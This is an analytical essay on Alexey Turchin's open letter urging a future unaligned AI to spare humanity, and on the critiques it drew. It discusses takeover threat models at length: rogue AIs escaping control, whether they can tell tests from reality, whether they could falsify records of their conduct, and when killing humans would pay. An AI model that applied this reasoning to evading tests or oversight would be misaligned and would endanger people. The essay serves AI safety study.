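# Alexey Turchin's "Message to Any Future AI" and its arguments for sparing humanity

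## What the letter is and why Turchin wrote it

*Message to Any Future AI*, by Alexey Turchin, is an open letter to artificial intelligence that humans no longer control. Turchin published it in November 2017 and has revised it since. The subtitle, which is the same in versions 0.7 and 0.79, states his thesis: "There are several instrumental reasons why exterminating humanity is not in your interest." An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a goal one already has, whatever that goal is. Turchin accepts the goal of an AI that doesn't care about people and tries to show that the AI would be more likely to reach that goal with humans alive.

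The standard example of such an AI is the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual story, it takes apart the Earth and everyone on it for material, then moves on to the rest of the universe. Turchin names it as his main addressee. This choice makes sense because paperclips have nothing to do with human welfare, and an argument that persuades a paperclip maximizer should persuade most other agents with goals.

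Turchin is a Russian author, born in 1973, who writes about life extension and existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival) and has worked at the Foundation Science for Life Extension in Moscow since 2010, according to Arch Mission's short biography *Alexey Turchin*. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) called him a transhumanist, someone who hopes to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing.

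### The versions

The earliest date attached to the letter is 9 November 2017, on a page of the Russian literary site Proza.ru. The page's Russian title is cut off in the middle of the phrase "do not kill". The page now opens with the 2021 English text of *Message to Any Future AI*, so it doesn't show what Turchin posted that day.

Turchin posted version 0.7 on 25 November 2017, under the username turchin, to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He also posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, and marked it there as an entry for the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for ideas on how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The organisers, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, reported more than 40 entries and named six winners, who shared $15,000. Turchin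 was not among them. First prize went to Scott Garrabrant for a taxonomy of what goes wrong when one optimizes a proxy instead of the real goal, a much narrower piece of work than Turchin's letter.

Turchin has said that he put a copy on PhilPapers, an index of philosophy papers, some time before 2021. The copy there now is version 0.79, Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), which he dated September of that year. It makes the same main claims as version 0.7 and adds replies to critics, some further arguments, and a one-sentence section asking the AI not to kill us. Both versions begin by telling the AI to use the latest text that Turchin has authorised. If he dies, the authority passes to a "person X", whom he declines to name for safety reasons but expects the AI to identify.

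### The intended reader

Turchin writes mostly for what he calls a Young AI, which is above human level and still improving itself but not yet superintelligent. He thinks this kind is the most dangerous because it understands little, its competitors press it to hurry, and humans can still switch it off, which gives it a motive to strike first.

It is also the kind of AI that a letter might influence. Turchin accepts that a superintelligence would reach all his conclusions without help, but he worries that it would do so only after deciding what to do about humans. He spent about a year thinking the arguments through, and estimates that an AI would still need days if it thought a hundred times faster but was otherwise like him. Those days would matter to an AI racing against rivals. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether explaining this undermined the letter, Turchin answered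 that a Young AI is not omnipotent, and that he would be content if an AI found the same arguments unaided.

Turchin asks the AI to be benevolent. In the letter this means preserving human lives and civilization, preventing suffering and respecting human wishes, even if the AI does so only as a means to some other goal. He prefers not to define benevolence more exactly, because any definition might be subtly wrong and a powerful AI would then carry out the error. His example of such a definition is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if it were wiser and had longer to think. Turchin objects that this assumes, among other things, that human values can merge into one and that only human values count. He would rather let the AI imagine benevolence from scratch, and he offers some hints in case it gets stuck: nobody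 dies, ageing is curable, nobody rewrites a human mind against its owner's will, and most people now living would agree that the result isn't hell.

Leaving the definition open makes sense if the AI sincerely wants to get it right, but a paperclip maximizer would choose the least demanding definition that will pass. Turchin sees this problem, and distinguishes benevolence that an AI displays to an observer for practical reasons from a sincere "general benevolence" toward all beings. The first kind, he writes in version 0.79, "will turn off as soon as the peer control disappears". But instrumental reasons can be expected to produce the first kind, so if the letter works as its subtitle describes, the AI will behave well for as long as it believes that doing so serves its goals.

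Turchin tells any AI that knows it is already benevolent to ignore the letter, because he expects the text to contain mistakes, and a flawed argument could harm an AI that had nothing wrong with it. He worries most about his claim that the AI may be living in a simulation, since an AI that believed this might stop serving its actual makers and start serving imaginary ones. He describes publishing the letter as a case of the unilateralist's curse, Nick Bostrom's term for what happens when many people could each take a risky step alone and the least cautious of them takes it. He published it anyway because he saw nobody who could send a better message.

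However, an AI that wrongly believes itself benevolent will also follow this instruction and ignore the letter. Turchin concedes this, giving the example of a machine that maximizes smiles in the belief that it is making people happy.

### Why he thought it urgent

Turchin based his timetable on the assumption that performance on most AI benchmarks had doubled every year for five years, and that AI in 2017 was five to seven doublings below human level. At that rate, an AI able to understand simple human language and something of the world around it would appear between 2022 and 2024. He thought it improbable that anyone would have a proven, universal theory of AI safety by 2022, and even less probable that every team building AI would have accepted it. This extrapolation is crude, but the dates were a good guess. Chatbots that handle ordinary language reached the general public in late 2022,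 and there is still no proven, universal theory of AI safety.

Turchin also wrote the letter partly to give a future AI something better to read than the existing literature on self-improving AI. He assumes that an AI interested in improving itself will turn to that literature first. Much of it describes how a machine might trick its owners into letting it out, copy itself across the internet and build its own infrastructure. The writers meant these descriptions as warnings, but Turchin fears that a Young AI could read them as recommendations, or as an account of how an AI normally behaves. He compares this to Sonia Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that publications exaggerating how easy bioweapons are to make may attract terrorists to them.

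Turchin also wanted to pre-empt malicious messages. If plain text can sway an AI, a malicious person could write a message claiming, for example, to be the only real inhabitant of a simulation and demanding obedience. Turchin therefore makes such claims about himself first. He lists several and asserts that at least one is true, including that he is the messenger of the simulation's owners and that he knows how to work miracles. In version 0.79 he says that to stop Russian hackers from meddling with future AI, "I have to become such a Russian hacker". It is hard to know how seriously to take this. An AI that noticed the stated motive would have good reason to discount the claims, and perhaps some of the arguments around them.

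### The last level of defence

Turchin offers the letter as a last resort rather than a plan for AI safety. It belongs to the final step in a series of defences, each of which matters only if the earlier ones have failed. The first is to prevent the creation of advanced AI, or to slow it down so that people have time for something more robust. A variant is to use narrow AI, or a human mind copied into a computer, to stop anyone from building the dangerous kind. The second is to solve the alignment problem and give the solution to whoever builds the first advanced AI, which Turchin calls the main and most workable approach. The third is a protective system inside the AI, which might catch it at the moment it turns on its makers. The fourth is to confine the AI to an environment it cannot leave. Messages come last and are meant for an AI that is already at large.

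Turchin puts the chance that his message, or a more sophisticated one, would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%. In the summary of both versions, he also says that publishing the text raises humanity's chances of survival by something on the order of 1%. These are different quantities. If there is a 50% chance that an unsafe AI gets loose, a 1% chance of converting it adds half a percentage point to the chance of survival. His wording is loose enough to allow for that difference, but he derives neither number, and both are best read as his way of saying that the benefit is small but worth having.

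Turchin thinks no message will influence a runaway economic process with no single agent in charge, an AI too stupid to follow the argument, or an AI designed to disregard remote possibilities.

Turchin wrote the letter because even a very small chance of saving everyone seems worth a few months of one man's writing, provided the letter does no harm of its own. Nobody has to build anything or persuade a laboratory to cooperate, though Turchin would like AI researchers to show the text to their systems early. The letter only has to be somewhere an AI will read it.

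### Five kinds of message, forty arguments

Turchin sorts his material into five kinds of message:

- Explanations tell a Young AI why obeying humans, staying easy to switch off and improving itself slowly would help it reach any goal it may have.
- "Easter eggs", named after the surprises programmers hide in software, make the AI doubt its picture of reality, chiefly by suggesting that it is in a simulation which tests how it treats people.
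- "Philosophical landmines" are problems, perhaps unsolvable, that he hopes will bring a hostile AI to a halt.
- The "AI elf" is a bargain in which humans bring the AI into existence and the AI repays them with benevolence.
- An appeal to usefulness holds that living humans, as workers or sources of information for example, are worth more to the AI than the atoms in their bodies.

The landmines fit oddly with the rest of the letter. They include the questions of why anything exists and whether the AI reading the text is actual or merely possible, and the claim that every final goal is meaningless. The last entry is "42". Turchin tells benevolent AIs to skip this section and advises the others to put it off until they have acted on the explanations and the Easter eggs. He admits that a landmine might destroy an AI but gives no control over it. He doesn't discuss a further problem, which is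 that all his other arguments depend on the AI wanting something. If an AI came to think its goal was meaningless and did not halt, it would lose its instrumental reasons for keeping humans alive along with the goal.

Turchin counts around 40 arguments across the five kinds. In one of the explanations, he tells the AI that its makers may have hidden circuit breakers in its code, set to trip at its first thought of revolt. The AI cannot safely look for them, because looking might set them off. Turchin bases this on "our commitment" to install such devices in every AI, but he cannot make that commitment for the people who build AIs. He grants that most arguments of this sort are weak but includes them anyway, "hoping that at least one will work" (version 0.79).

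If there are n independent arguments, and each has a chance p of persuading the AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Forty arguments with a 1% chance each would give about 33%. Turchin's overall estimate is about 1%, which forty independent arguments would reach if each had only a one in 4,000 chance. Some of the difference comes from AIs that no message can influence. The rest suggests that the arguments are either extremely weak or not really independent. There is good reason to doubt their independence, because Turchin describes most of them as resembling Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an enormous gain or loss can justify a minor precaution. An AI that rejects this reasoning will reject most of the forty together.

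Turchin also gives a second, more defensible version of the strategy. Even if the AI finds no single argument convincing, it can give each a small probability, add up what it stands to lose if some of them are right, and compare the total with what it would give up by leaving humans alone. Overlap between the arguments still lowers the total, but the combined risk may be enough to justify sparing humans if the AI would give up little by doing so.

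### Forerunners

Turchin acknowledges that other people had written to future machines before him. J. Storrs Hall wrote the preface to his 2007 book *Beyond AI* as an open letter to future AIs. He urged them to keep the "clunky, preliminary, primitive consciences" that humans had given them and to study what a conscience is for, because it would help them cooperate with one another. Turchin seems to have learned of this letter only after posting version 0.7, which does not mention Hall. The comments at the end of version 0.79 include one from Hall that begins "I did this 10 years ago."

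The artist George Widener takes a different approach by making intricate pictures out of digits, which he believes only a future AI will be able to solve. According to Turchin, Widener hopes that entertaining an AI this way will make it more interested in keeping humans alive.

Turchin builds more on Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal than on anything else he cites. Nelson suggested deterring a rogue AI by making it unsure whether its world was real. Turchin also draws somewhat on Bostrom's 2016 "Hail Mary" paper, about AIs elsewhere in the universe, and lists James Miller's book *Singularity Rising* (2012), saying only that its ideas are similar to Nelson's.

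## Simulation tests and reputation with other AIs

### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson posted his proposal in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI that wants only to work out some number to 400 decimal places, and is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do it. Nelson supposed that nobody in 2007 could affect which future came about, but that he could still make a promise. If the friendly AI came first, he would ask it to:

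1. make a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations;
2. run the copy in a simulated world until it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity;
3. switch the copy off if it goes ahead, so that it never gets its number, or let it finish the calculation harmlessly if it spares humanity.

In the other future, the rogue AI is real and there is no friendly AI to punish it. It has read the internet, so it knows about the promise. It sees exactly what the copy would see, so it can't tell which of the two it is. This is called indexical uncertainty, which means that an agent can know a great deal about the world without knowing where in it, or in which version of it, the agent is. The rogue AI therefore has a reason to spare humans even though nobody is watching.

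Nelson worked through a numerical example in a draft on his blog, where he also posted *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). The AI in his example scores 1 if it takes over without regard for anyone, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves people reasonable freedom. If it is in the simulation, disregarding people scores 0 instead. So it should leave people that freedom if it thinks the chance of being simulated is above 0.001.

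The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let p be the chance that the AI is in such a test, L the share of its goal that it loses by failing, and c the share that it gives up by sparing humans. On average, killing everyone is worth 1 − pL and sparing them is worth 1 − c. Sparing them is better when

p × L > c.

The philosopher Adam Elga had published a human version of the argument in 2004. He argued that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender if he might be a duplicate whose makers will torture him for refusing. Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion, and Nelson guessed that Elga himself would not give in. Nelson admitted that no human would accept such an argument and hoped only that some AI might.

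### What Turchin adds

Turchin thinks a rogue AI could doubt Nelson's promise. It might not believe that Nelson would ever have access to a friendly AI, that the friendly AI could model the rogue AI accurately, or that anyone would build a friendly AI at all. He therefore drops Nelson from the plan, so that any one friendly AI would be enough, whoever builds it and wherever in the universe it is. In version 0.79, he asks such AIs to simulate the most likely rogue AIs in very large numbers and punish those that don't behave benevolently. Turchin also expects tests to arise from ordinary engineering, because developers test an AI before releasing it, and a self-improving AI will want to test its successor.

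The argument uses large numbers of simulations because friendly AI may be unlikely. Suppose a friendly AI has a chance f of arriving instead of the rogue one, and would then run N copies of the rogue. A rogue AI that simply counts copies will put its chance of being simulated at fN / (fN + 1 − f). If f is only 1% and N is 1,000, the result is about 91%. Turchin thinks a friendly AI with a galaxy at its disposal could run billions of copies. It would also have more at stake than the rogue, since human welfare is its main goal and the rogue gains very little by killing people.

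Turchin also adds an unknown number of nested simulations. An AI that believes it was built in China might be an American AI in a simulated China, and if it breaks out, it may only reach another simulation where it is still being watched. The idea is meant to make an AI that has escaped one simulation doubt that it is free, though it doesn't make a test any more likely. Turchin suggests that people only need to announce the nested simulations, not build them. That seems optimistic, because an AI that can read the announcement can also read his remark that nobody has to carry it out.

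### Half a per cent

Bostrom's simulation argument, from 2003, says that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations become able to simulate large numbers of minds like ours, almost none of those that can do so bother, or we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves. Turchin applies this to AIs. If a young AI exists at all, the necessary computing power is probably on its way, and later AIs will have reasons to re-run the moment when the first one appeared. One reason is to study how such moments go wrong. In version 0.79 he gives minimum probabilities for three claims, which he multiplies together:

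- The AI is in a simulation: 0.5.
- The simulation is testing its behaviour: 0.1.
- The main thing tested is how it treats its creators: 0.1.

The product is 0.005. Turchin compares this with the one millionth of its resources that the AI would use to preserve humans, an estimate based on how little of the universe they need. Dividing 0.005 by 0.000001 gives his 5,000-fold gain. He treats L as 1, meaning an AI that fails the test loses everything.

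Turchin doesn't derive any of the three probabilities, though the margin is wide enough that he could be badly wrong about them and still have a case. The margin is much narrower if benevolence takes more of the AI's resources. Elsewhere in the same version, he asks the AI to spend at least 0.001 of its resources on humans, and at 0.001 the gain is only fivefold.

A bigger difficulty is that some simulators might reward the opposite behaviour. Let q be the chance of a test in which sparing humans is the wrong answer, with the same stakes. The condition becomes (p − q) × L > c, and if q is as large as p, the argument fails however small c is. Such tests are not much stranger than Turchin's. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the speculative possibility that AIs will help a takeover because they expect future AIs to reward them for it. Turchin can reply that friendly civilizations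 have an obvious motive to run his kind of test, and that it is harder to see who would run the other kind. That is a reason to think p is larger than q, but he needs an estimate of the difference and doesn't give one.

### Hints and recognisable tests

Turchin offers the AI some evidence that its world is artificial. He notes that the Sun and Moon look the same size from Earth, and that the Chelyabinsk meteorite struck on the same day an unrelated asteroid made its closest approach to Earth. A reader of version 0.7 on LessWrong asked why a test would contain clues at all, since an AI might learn to behave well only when it noticed them and then fail in the real world.

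Turchin first answered that the clues should be just strong enough to create doubt. When the reader persisted, he turned to Nelson's promise, which needs no clues because it relies on a fact about the past that both the real AI and the copy know. This answer is much better, and with it he could drop the meteorite. It also limits what the letter can contribute. A faithful simulation of our history would include the letter, so an AI that finds it learns only that some people wanted such tests, not whether it is in a simulation.

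The argument works only if the AI can't tell a test from the real thing. If it can, p drops to almost nothing once the AI is actually at large, which is when humans need the protection. Good behaviour in a test may also have the wrong cause. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right instead of looking for coins. The study, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tries to measure how strongly a model seeks reward by instilling contrasting beliefs in it.

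That is similar to Turchin's project, since he also hopes to change what an AI does by changing what it believes, but it is still far from his conclusion. A model under development has real evaluators who score it. It could care a great deal about their scores and give no weight to simulators in another galaxy.

### Hobson's objection

Donald Hobson made a simpler objection to an early version of the letter. An AI that values only what happens in the real world doesn't care what happens in a simulation, so it will act as if its world is real even if it suspects otherwise. For such an AI, L in the formula is zero and the 5,000-fold gain disappears.

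Nelson anticipated this problem in December 2007, when he listed things that could make an AI impossible to deter, among them a goal that refers explicitly to things "outside any simulation". His own example mostly avoids the problem, because a number calculated inside a simulation has still been calculated. But the paperclip maximizer, Turchin's main addressee, is the kind of AI Hobson has in mind, because a simulated paperclip isn't a real one.

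Turchin gives several replies in version 0.79. One is that there may be no real world, only simulations that run by themselves as a consequence of natural law, but this seems too remote a possibility to matter much. A better reply is that developers may test an AI in a simulation before releasing a copy of it. If the AI misbehaves there, the copy is never released to make real paperclips, so the AI loses something real. This reply applies only to tests by the AI's own makers, but an AI that thinks it has escaped can't be certain that it isn't still in such a test.

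Turchin's main reply is that even if the AI is in the real world, another AI may be watching or may later find out what it did.

### The hitchhiker who has already arrived

Turchin uses Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem from decision theory, to explain why this should matter. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and would take him to town for a payment on arrival. The man has no money with him, and once he is in town he will have no reason to pay. A driver who can foresee this will leave him there unless he is someone who would pay anyway.

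In Turchin's version, the AI is the hitchhiker. Humans bring it into existence, which helps almost any goal it might have, and they hope for benevolence in return. But the driver in the story refuses passengers who won't pay, whereas humans can't reliably avoid creating AIs that won't be benevolent. They can't yet read an AI's intentions well enough, and they are building AIs anyway. Turchin accepts that if one person declines to build an AI, someone else will. He answers that it would be a different AI with different goals, so each possible AI still owes its existence to the people who chose it. That may be true, but an AI reading the letter already exists, so it keeps that benefit whether or not it is benevolent in return.

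Turchin writes the bargain out as the "AI Elf", an acausal deal, meaning one between parties who can't communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other will do. He gets to it by reversing Roko's Basilisk, a notorious thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who could have helped to create it and didn't. The Elf rewards people instead, and since singling out the helpers would amount to punishing everyone else, the reward is benevolence toward all. There are three parties:

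- The AI will be benevolent toward humans, whatever its final goal.
- Humans will create superintelligent AI as soon as possible, in a reasonably safe way and without goals that conflict with the AI's side of the deal.
- Observers, who might be aliens, the AI's own successors or the owners of a simulation, will take its treatment of humans as evidence of whether they can trust it.

Turchin can't commit humanity to the deal, and humanity's side of it conflicts with his own first line of defence, which is to prevent advanced AI or slow it down. Enforcement therefore depends on the observers.

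Turchin takes this role for outsiders partly from Bostrom's 2016 "Hail Mary" paper. Bostrom suggested giving an AI a goal that would make it want to follow the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse, in the hope that some of them had turned out well. The AI's designers would build in this goal rather than send the AI a message. Turchin is writing to an AI whose goals no one can change, so he can't make it care what other AIs want. He can only argue that their opinion will be useful to it.

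A reputation for sparing humanity would be useful only if observers cared how an AI treated creatures that could do nothing for it. People don't apply that standard very strictly to each other; vegetarians often do business with meat-eaters. One of Turchin's readers on LessWrong did suggest that humanity might give up meat for the sake of its reputation. Observers would also have to find out what the AI had done, and an AI able to exterminate humanity could probably falsify the record. Turchin answers that hiding one's character is worthwhile only if nobody will ever discover it, and that an agent would need to know an impossible amount about the future to be sure of that. This is a reasonable argument that there is a risk of exposure, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

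Finally, the reputation argument depends on observers caring whether an AI is trustworthy. Two powerful AIs that met in space might prefer to inspect each other's code or rely on their own strength. And if an AI spared humans because it had read that this would impress observers, a sensible observer would have little reason to trust it more.

The argument is more convincing if the observer is another AI built by humans, perhaps secretly or in another country, a possibility Turchin mentions. A Young AI with rivals needs allies, and a weaker rival would want to know how the Young AI treats those who can't fight back.

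### Paying instead of punishing

Another way to answer Hobson is to offer the simulated AI something real. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humanity ends up with a friendly superintelligence and a large part of the universe, it should simulate many civilizations on the verge of building AI. An AI that takes over one of these worlds passes the test if it leaves people alone and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, before it is clever enough to investigate whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on.

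A paperclip maximizer can make real paperclips out of real planets, so L is no longer zero. If s is the chance of being in such a simulation, the AI expects to gain 10 × s planets by sparing humans and to lose 1 − s planets, because it gives up the Earth only if the Earth is real. The deal is worth taking if s is above 1/11, or about 9%. At Turchin's half a per cent, the simulators would have to offer about 200 planets. Matolcsi says that ten is a made-up number and that future people can raise it, but the comparison shows how much Turchin's argument depends on assuming that the AI stands to lose everything.

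Matolcsi's proposal improves on Turchin's letter by having the AI change its code early, committing itself to benevolence while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation. As an AI spreads through space, it becomes harder for it to believe that anyone would simulate so much, and if it is benevolent only because it might be watched, its benevolence will fade. Turchin suggests that simulators might deceive an AI about its age and size, so even one that seems old and vast can't be sure it isn't simulated. Matolcsi notes that to make the early change, the AI would more or less have to solve the alignment problem for itself.

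Rogue AIs could run simulations too. When a reader raised this with Turchin, he replied that making a galaxy-sized friendly AI doubt its surroundings would take the energy of a million galaxies, and that keeping humans alive would take less. But a young AI would be easier to fool. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that after winning, a rogue AI could use a little compute to simulate its own youth, in which killing everyone has no bad consequences. If humanity had a one in 1,000 chance of winning and would then run a billion simulations, about 100 million from the rogue side would be enough to convince a young AI that humans were behind only 1% of those it might be in. Matolcsi answered that the reward takes more resources than the simulations, and that humans will offer more for the Earth than a paperclip maximizer will. For an AI that cares only about real planets,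 this seems right, since simulations that offer no reward don't affect its decision. An AI that only counts copies would be reassured by Bushnaq's simulations that killing everyone has no bad consequences.

### Can the winners afford it?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued in an earlier post that decision theory would not save humanity from a rogue AI. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, he said that the simulations and their number added nothing to the argument. He thought the underlying offer might work, in which people in worlds where alignment succeeds compensate AIs in worlds where it fails. Matolcsi largely agreed. For an ideal reasoner, a million simulations offering ten planets each are equivalent to one offering ten million planets. He kept the million simulations in his proposal for AIs that reason less ideally.

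Soares also held that a sane AI ignores threats. An agent known to give in to threats will receive more of them, so it has a good reason to refuse. Soares's objection is a greater problem for Turchin than for Matolcsi, who tries to leave every simulated AI glad that it exists. In version 0.79, Turchin warns the AI that failure may send it to its "personal hell".

Most of the exchange was about whether the successful worlds would have enough resources to save the others. Soares thought of them as branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where different outcomes of chance events all happen. Giving humanity a 50% chance doesn't imply that half the branches succeed, because the difficulty of the problem may lead to the same result in almost all of them. If success from here would take 75 lucky coin-flips, about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeds, and everything the survivors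 owned would not be enough to buy the others a single star. Branches that split off long ago may have better odds, but they also have many more doomed civilizations to rescue.

Matolcsi replied that the civilizations bargaining for our survival needn't be our near-twins, only similar enough to think of the same plan, and that chance could change more in a few years than Soares allowed. This seems the more plausible view of history, although nobody knows how to count the branches. Soares had also argued that simulators couldn't pick out the AIs that really exist from the vast number that merely might have. While negotiating a bet with Matolcsi, he accepted that this was wrong, because simulators could, for example, watch for real civilizations about to launch a rogue AI. He still thought that the AIs would mostly be trading with aliens that had purposes of their own, and expected the outcome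 to be "weird rather than nice".

It is also unclear whether anyone would keep the promise. Wei Dai, another commenter, saw nothing people could do today that would bind their successors, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books. Turchin commented that a young AI wouldn't know either, would put the chance at 0.5, and would still take the deal. That estimate assumes no information about whether people would keep the promise, but there is some. Matolcsi admitted that he wanted to commit himself now because he feared that, after a million safe years, ten planets would no longer seem worth it. With Turchin's other figures, an AI could put the chance at one in a hundred and still come out ahead. It would need much more confidence in the promise to accept Matolcsi's ten planets.

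## Option value and the cost of sparing humans

Some of Turchin's arguments would apply even to an AI that was sure nobody was watching it. They rest on the claims that living people may turn out to be useful and that keeping them alive takes very few resources.

### Kill later, if at all

An AI that spares humanity can still kill everyone later, but it can't undo killing them. Turchin thinks this matters most for a Young AI, because it still has much to learn. It might discover something about physics or game theory that makes humans valuable in a way it doesn't yet recognize. In version 0.79, he advises the AI to put off irreversible acts at least until it has finished improving itself, and he also mentions waiting until it has explored the whole universe.

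Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose that keeping people alive in the meantime costs the AI c, and that there is a chance u that it will find a use for them worth V. Waiting is better than killing them now if

u × V > c.

The AI doesn't have to know what the use would be. It only has to admit that there might be one.

In 2023 another group of writers published a similar letter to a future superintelligence, and a reader answered it in the role of an AI that wants only to make squiggles. The AI agreed that it would probably keep humans for a while, since doing so would take few resources. But its first priority was to work out its best strategy, and once it had, uncertainty would no longer be a reason to keep them. People would then survive only if they really did help it make squiggles.

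This is a good reply, and it turns option value into a reason for delay. The length of the delay depends on what the AI still has to find out. It could learn most things about human abilities without leaving Earth, and probably quickly. But it can't learn here who else lives in the universe and whether they would care what happened to us. An AI that waits for that information is really acting on the reputation argument.

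Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that more galaxies become unreachable as the universe expands. An AI that loses time by leaving the Earth alone will never reach some of them. A Young AI that waits may also be switched off. The AI therefore has to weigh the irreversible losses from waiting against those from destroying humanity, but Turchin counts only the losses from destroying humanity.

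### What living people might be good for

Turchin's suggestions for how an AI could use humans vary a lot in quality. Humans could work for the AI, since their bodies repair themselves, reproduce and need little energy. His example is sorting garbage, though he admits that nanotechnology could do it with fewer resources. The AI could also use human brains as computers, or run copies of human minds as parts of itself.

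A Young AI needs people to run the power stations and make the chips, but this need won't last. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post about humanity's prospects under superintelligence, says that technologically mature AIs have no instrumental use for humanity's future.

Humans are more plausible as a source of information. An AI that expands into space will want to know what kinds of alien AI it may meet. Turchin suggests that it could simulate many versions of the period in which AI first appeared and see what kinds emerge. People who lived through that period would help it get the details right. The AI might also sell people, or information about them, to an alien AI or a benevolent one.

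An AI could do much of this with recordings. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store the information about humans. He recommends that an AI determined to kill everyone do it reversibly, by freezing their brains or scanning them and keeping the data almost forever. It could then bring people back when it could more easily spare the resources. Turchin wants to be uploaded himself, and he jokes that an AI would have to do this to predict his arguments properly.

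An AI could therefore keep most of the option value without keeping anyone alive. The best objection is that a Young AI may not be able to scan eight billion brains, or to know whether its scans have missed something important, so keeping people alive is the safest way to preserve the information. But freezing brains is easier than scanning them, and the AI's scanners will improve. It might also keep a few thousand people alive and record the rest. Each person knows something that nobody else does, as Turchin says, but the eight-billionth person probably adds very little to what an AI can learn from the others.

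### The price of a habitat

Turchin begins his cost calculation with the International Space Station, which he says weighs 300 tonnes and supports six people. He assumes that an AI could build more efficiently, and allows 10 tonnes per person. Ten billion people would need 10¹¹ tonnes. The Earth's mass is 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, and he takes this to be half of the solid matter easily available in the inner solar system. The share that the AI would have to give up is

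10¹¹ / (1.2 × 10²²) ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one part in 100 billion. Turchin writes this as "10E-11", which a calculator would read as 10⁻¹⁰, but his working shows that he means 10⁻¹¹.

Turchin's own figures for the space station work out to 50 tonnes per person. That raises the share to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, or one part in 24 billion. The increase makes no practical difference, because the AI could use 24,000 times as much before it reached the one millionth of its resources that he asks for.

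What he is pricing matters much more. He calls the result the price of human atoms, but it is the price of a habitat. Human bodies weigh about a billion tonnes in total by his estimate, a hundredth of the habitat's mass. He also considers cheaper and dearer forms of survival, and his figures give these shares:

| What the AI keeps | Mass in tonnes | Share of available solid matter |
|---|---|---|
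| Stored data about humans | a few billionths | under 10⁻³⁰ |
| A small group in a space base | a few thousand | under 10⁻¹⁸ |
| The matter in everyone's bodies | 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| A habitat for 10 billion people, 10 tonnes each | 10¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| The same habitat, 50 tonnes each | 5 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The Earth, left intact | 6 × 10²¹ | about half |

An AI could accept all of this and still dismantle the Earth. Turchin concedes that if it is in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, "the Earth as a planet is doomed" (version 0.79), and he thinks even a benevolent AI might be in a hurry. He still recommends keeping the Earth, because it may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe and because its gravity makes it a worse place to mine than the asteroid belt. But the belt has less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass, so an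 AI that wants a lot of matter will soon need other sources.

Delay may be a better measure than mass of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would mainly slow the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, and he expects that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth too. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. On this view, a patient AI would give up little by preserving the Earth, even though it is half of the nearby solid matter, because the AI has the rest of the universe to use. An AI that is impatient, or racing against others, could lose much more.

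### The survival inequality

Turchin puts the benefits and costs of sparing humans into one inequality:

satisfying the simulation's owners + other uses of humans + honouring the acausal deal − ending the danger from humans − human atoms and habitat > 0.

He says that this must hold at every moment of the AI's existence, since the AI has to find killing worthwhile only once.

The first term is the benefit of passing a simulated test, and the third is the AI Elf bargain. The simulation's owners are among the observers who would enforce that bargain, so Turchin partly counts the same benefit twice.

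Turchin writes that it is "safe to say" that humans are worth 1% of all the resources available to any future AI, but he doesn't estimate the uses of humans separately and gives no evidence for the figure. It would make humanity worth about a billion stars to an AI that owned the galaxy, yet in the same section he calls human utility "small and speculative". His argument doesn't need a figure this high, because it is a billion times larger than the cost he calculates for sparing humans.

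The atoms and habitat that an AI would give up by sparing humans are most valuable to it at the beginning. Turchin notes that human bodies are a convenient source of carbon for fuel and for building tiny machines. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) adds the energy in the rest of the biosphere, and Yudkowsky and Soares add the oceans, which an AI could boil off to cool its computers.

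In another LessWrong post, Turchin estimated the value of a small head start. If using human atoms let an AI begin expanding a fraction of a millisecond sooner, it would reach about 150 km farther, which could gain it more than 1,000 stars across the universe. He concluded that even a friendly AI might take people apart early on so that more sentient beings could live later. Yet 1,000 stars are only about 10⁻²¹ of the number he assumes exist.

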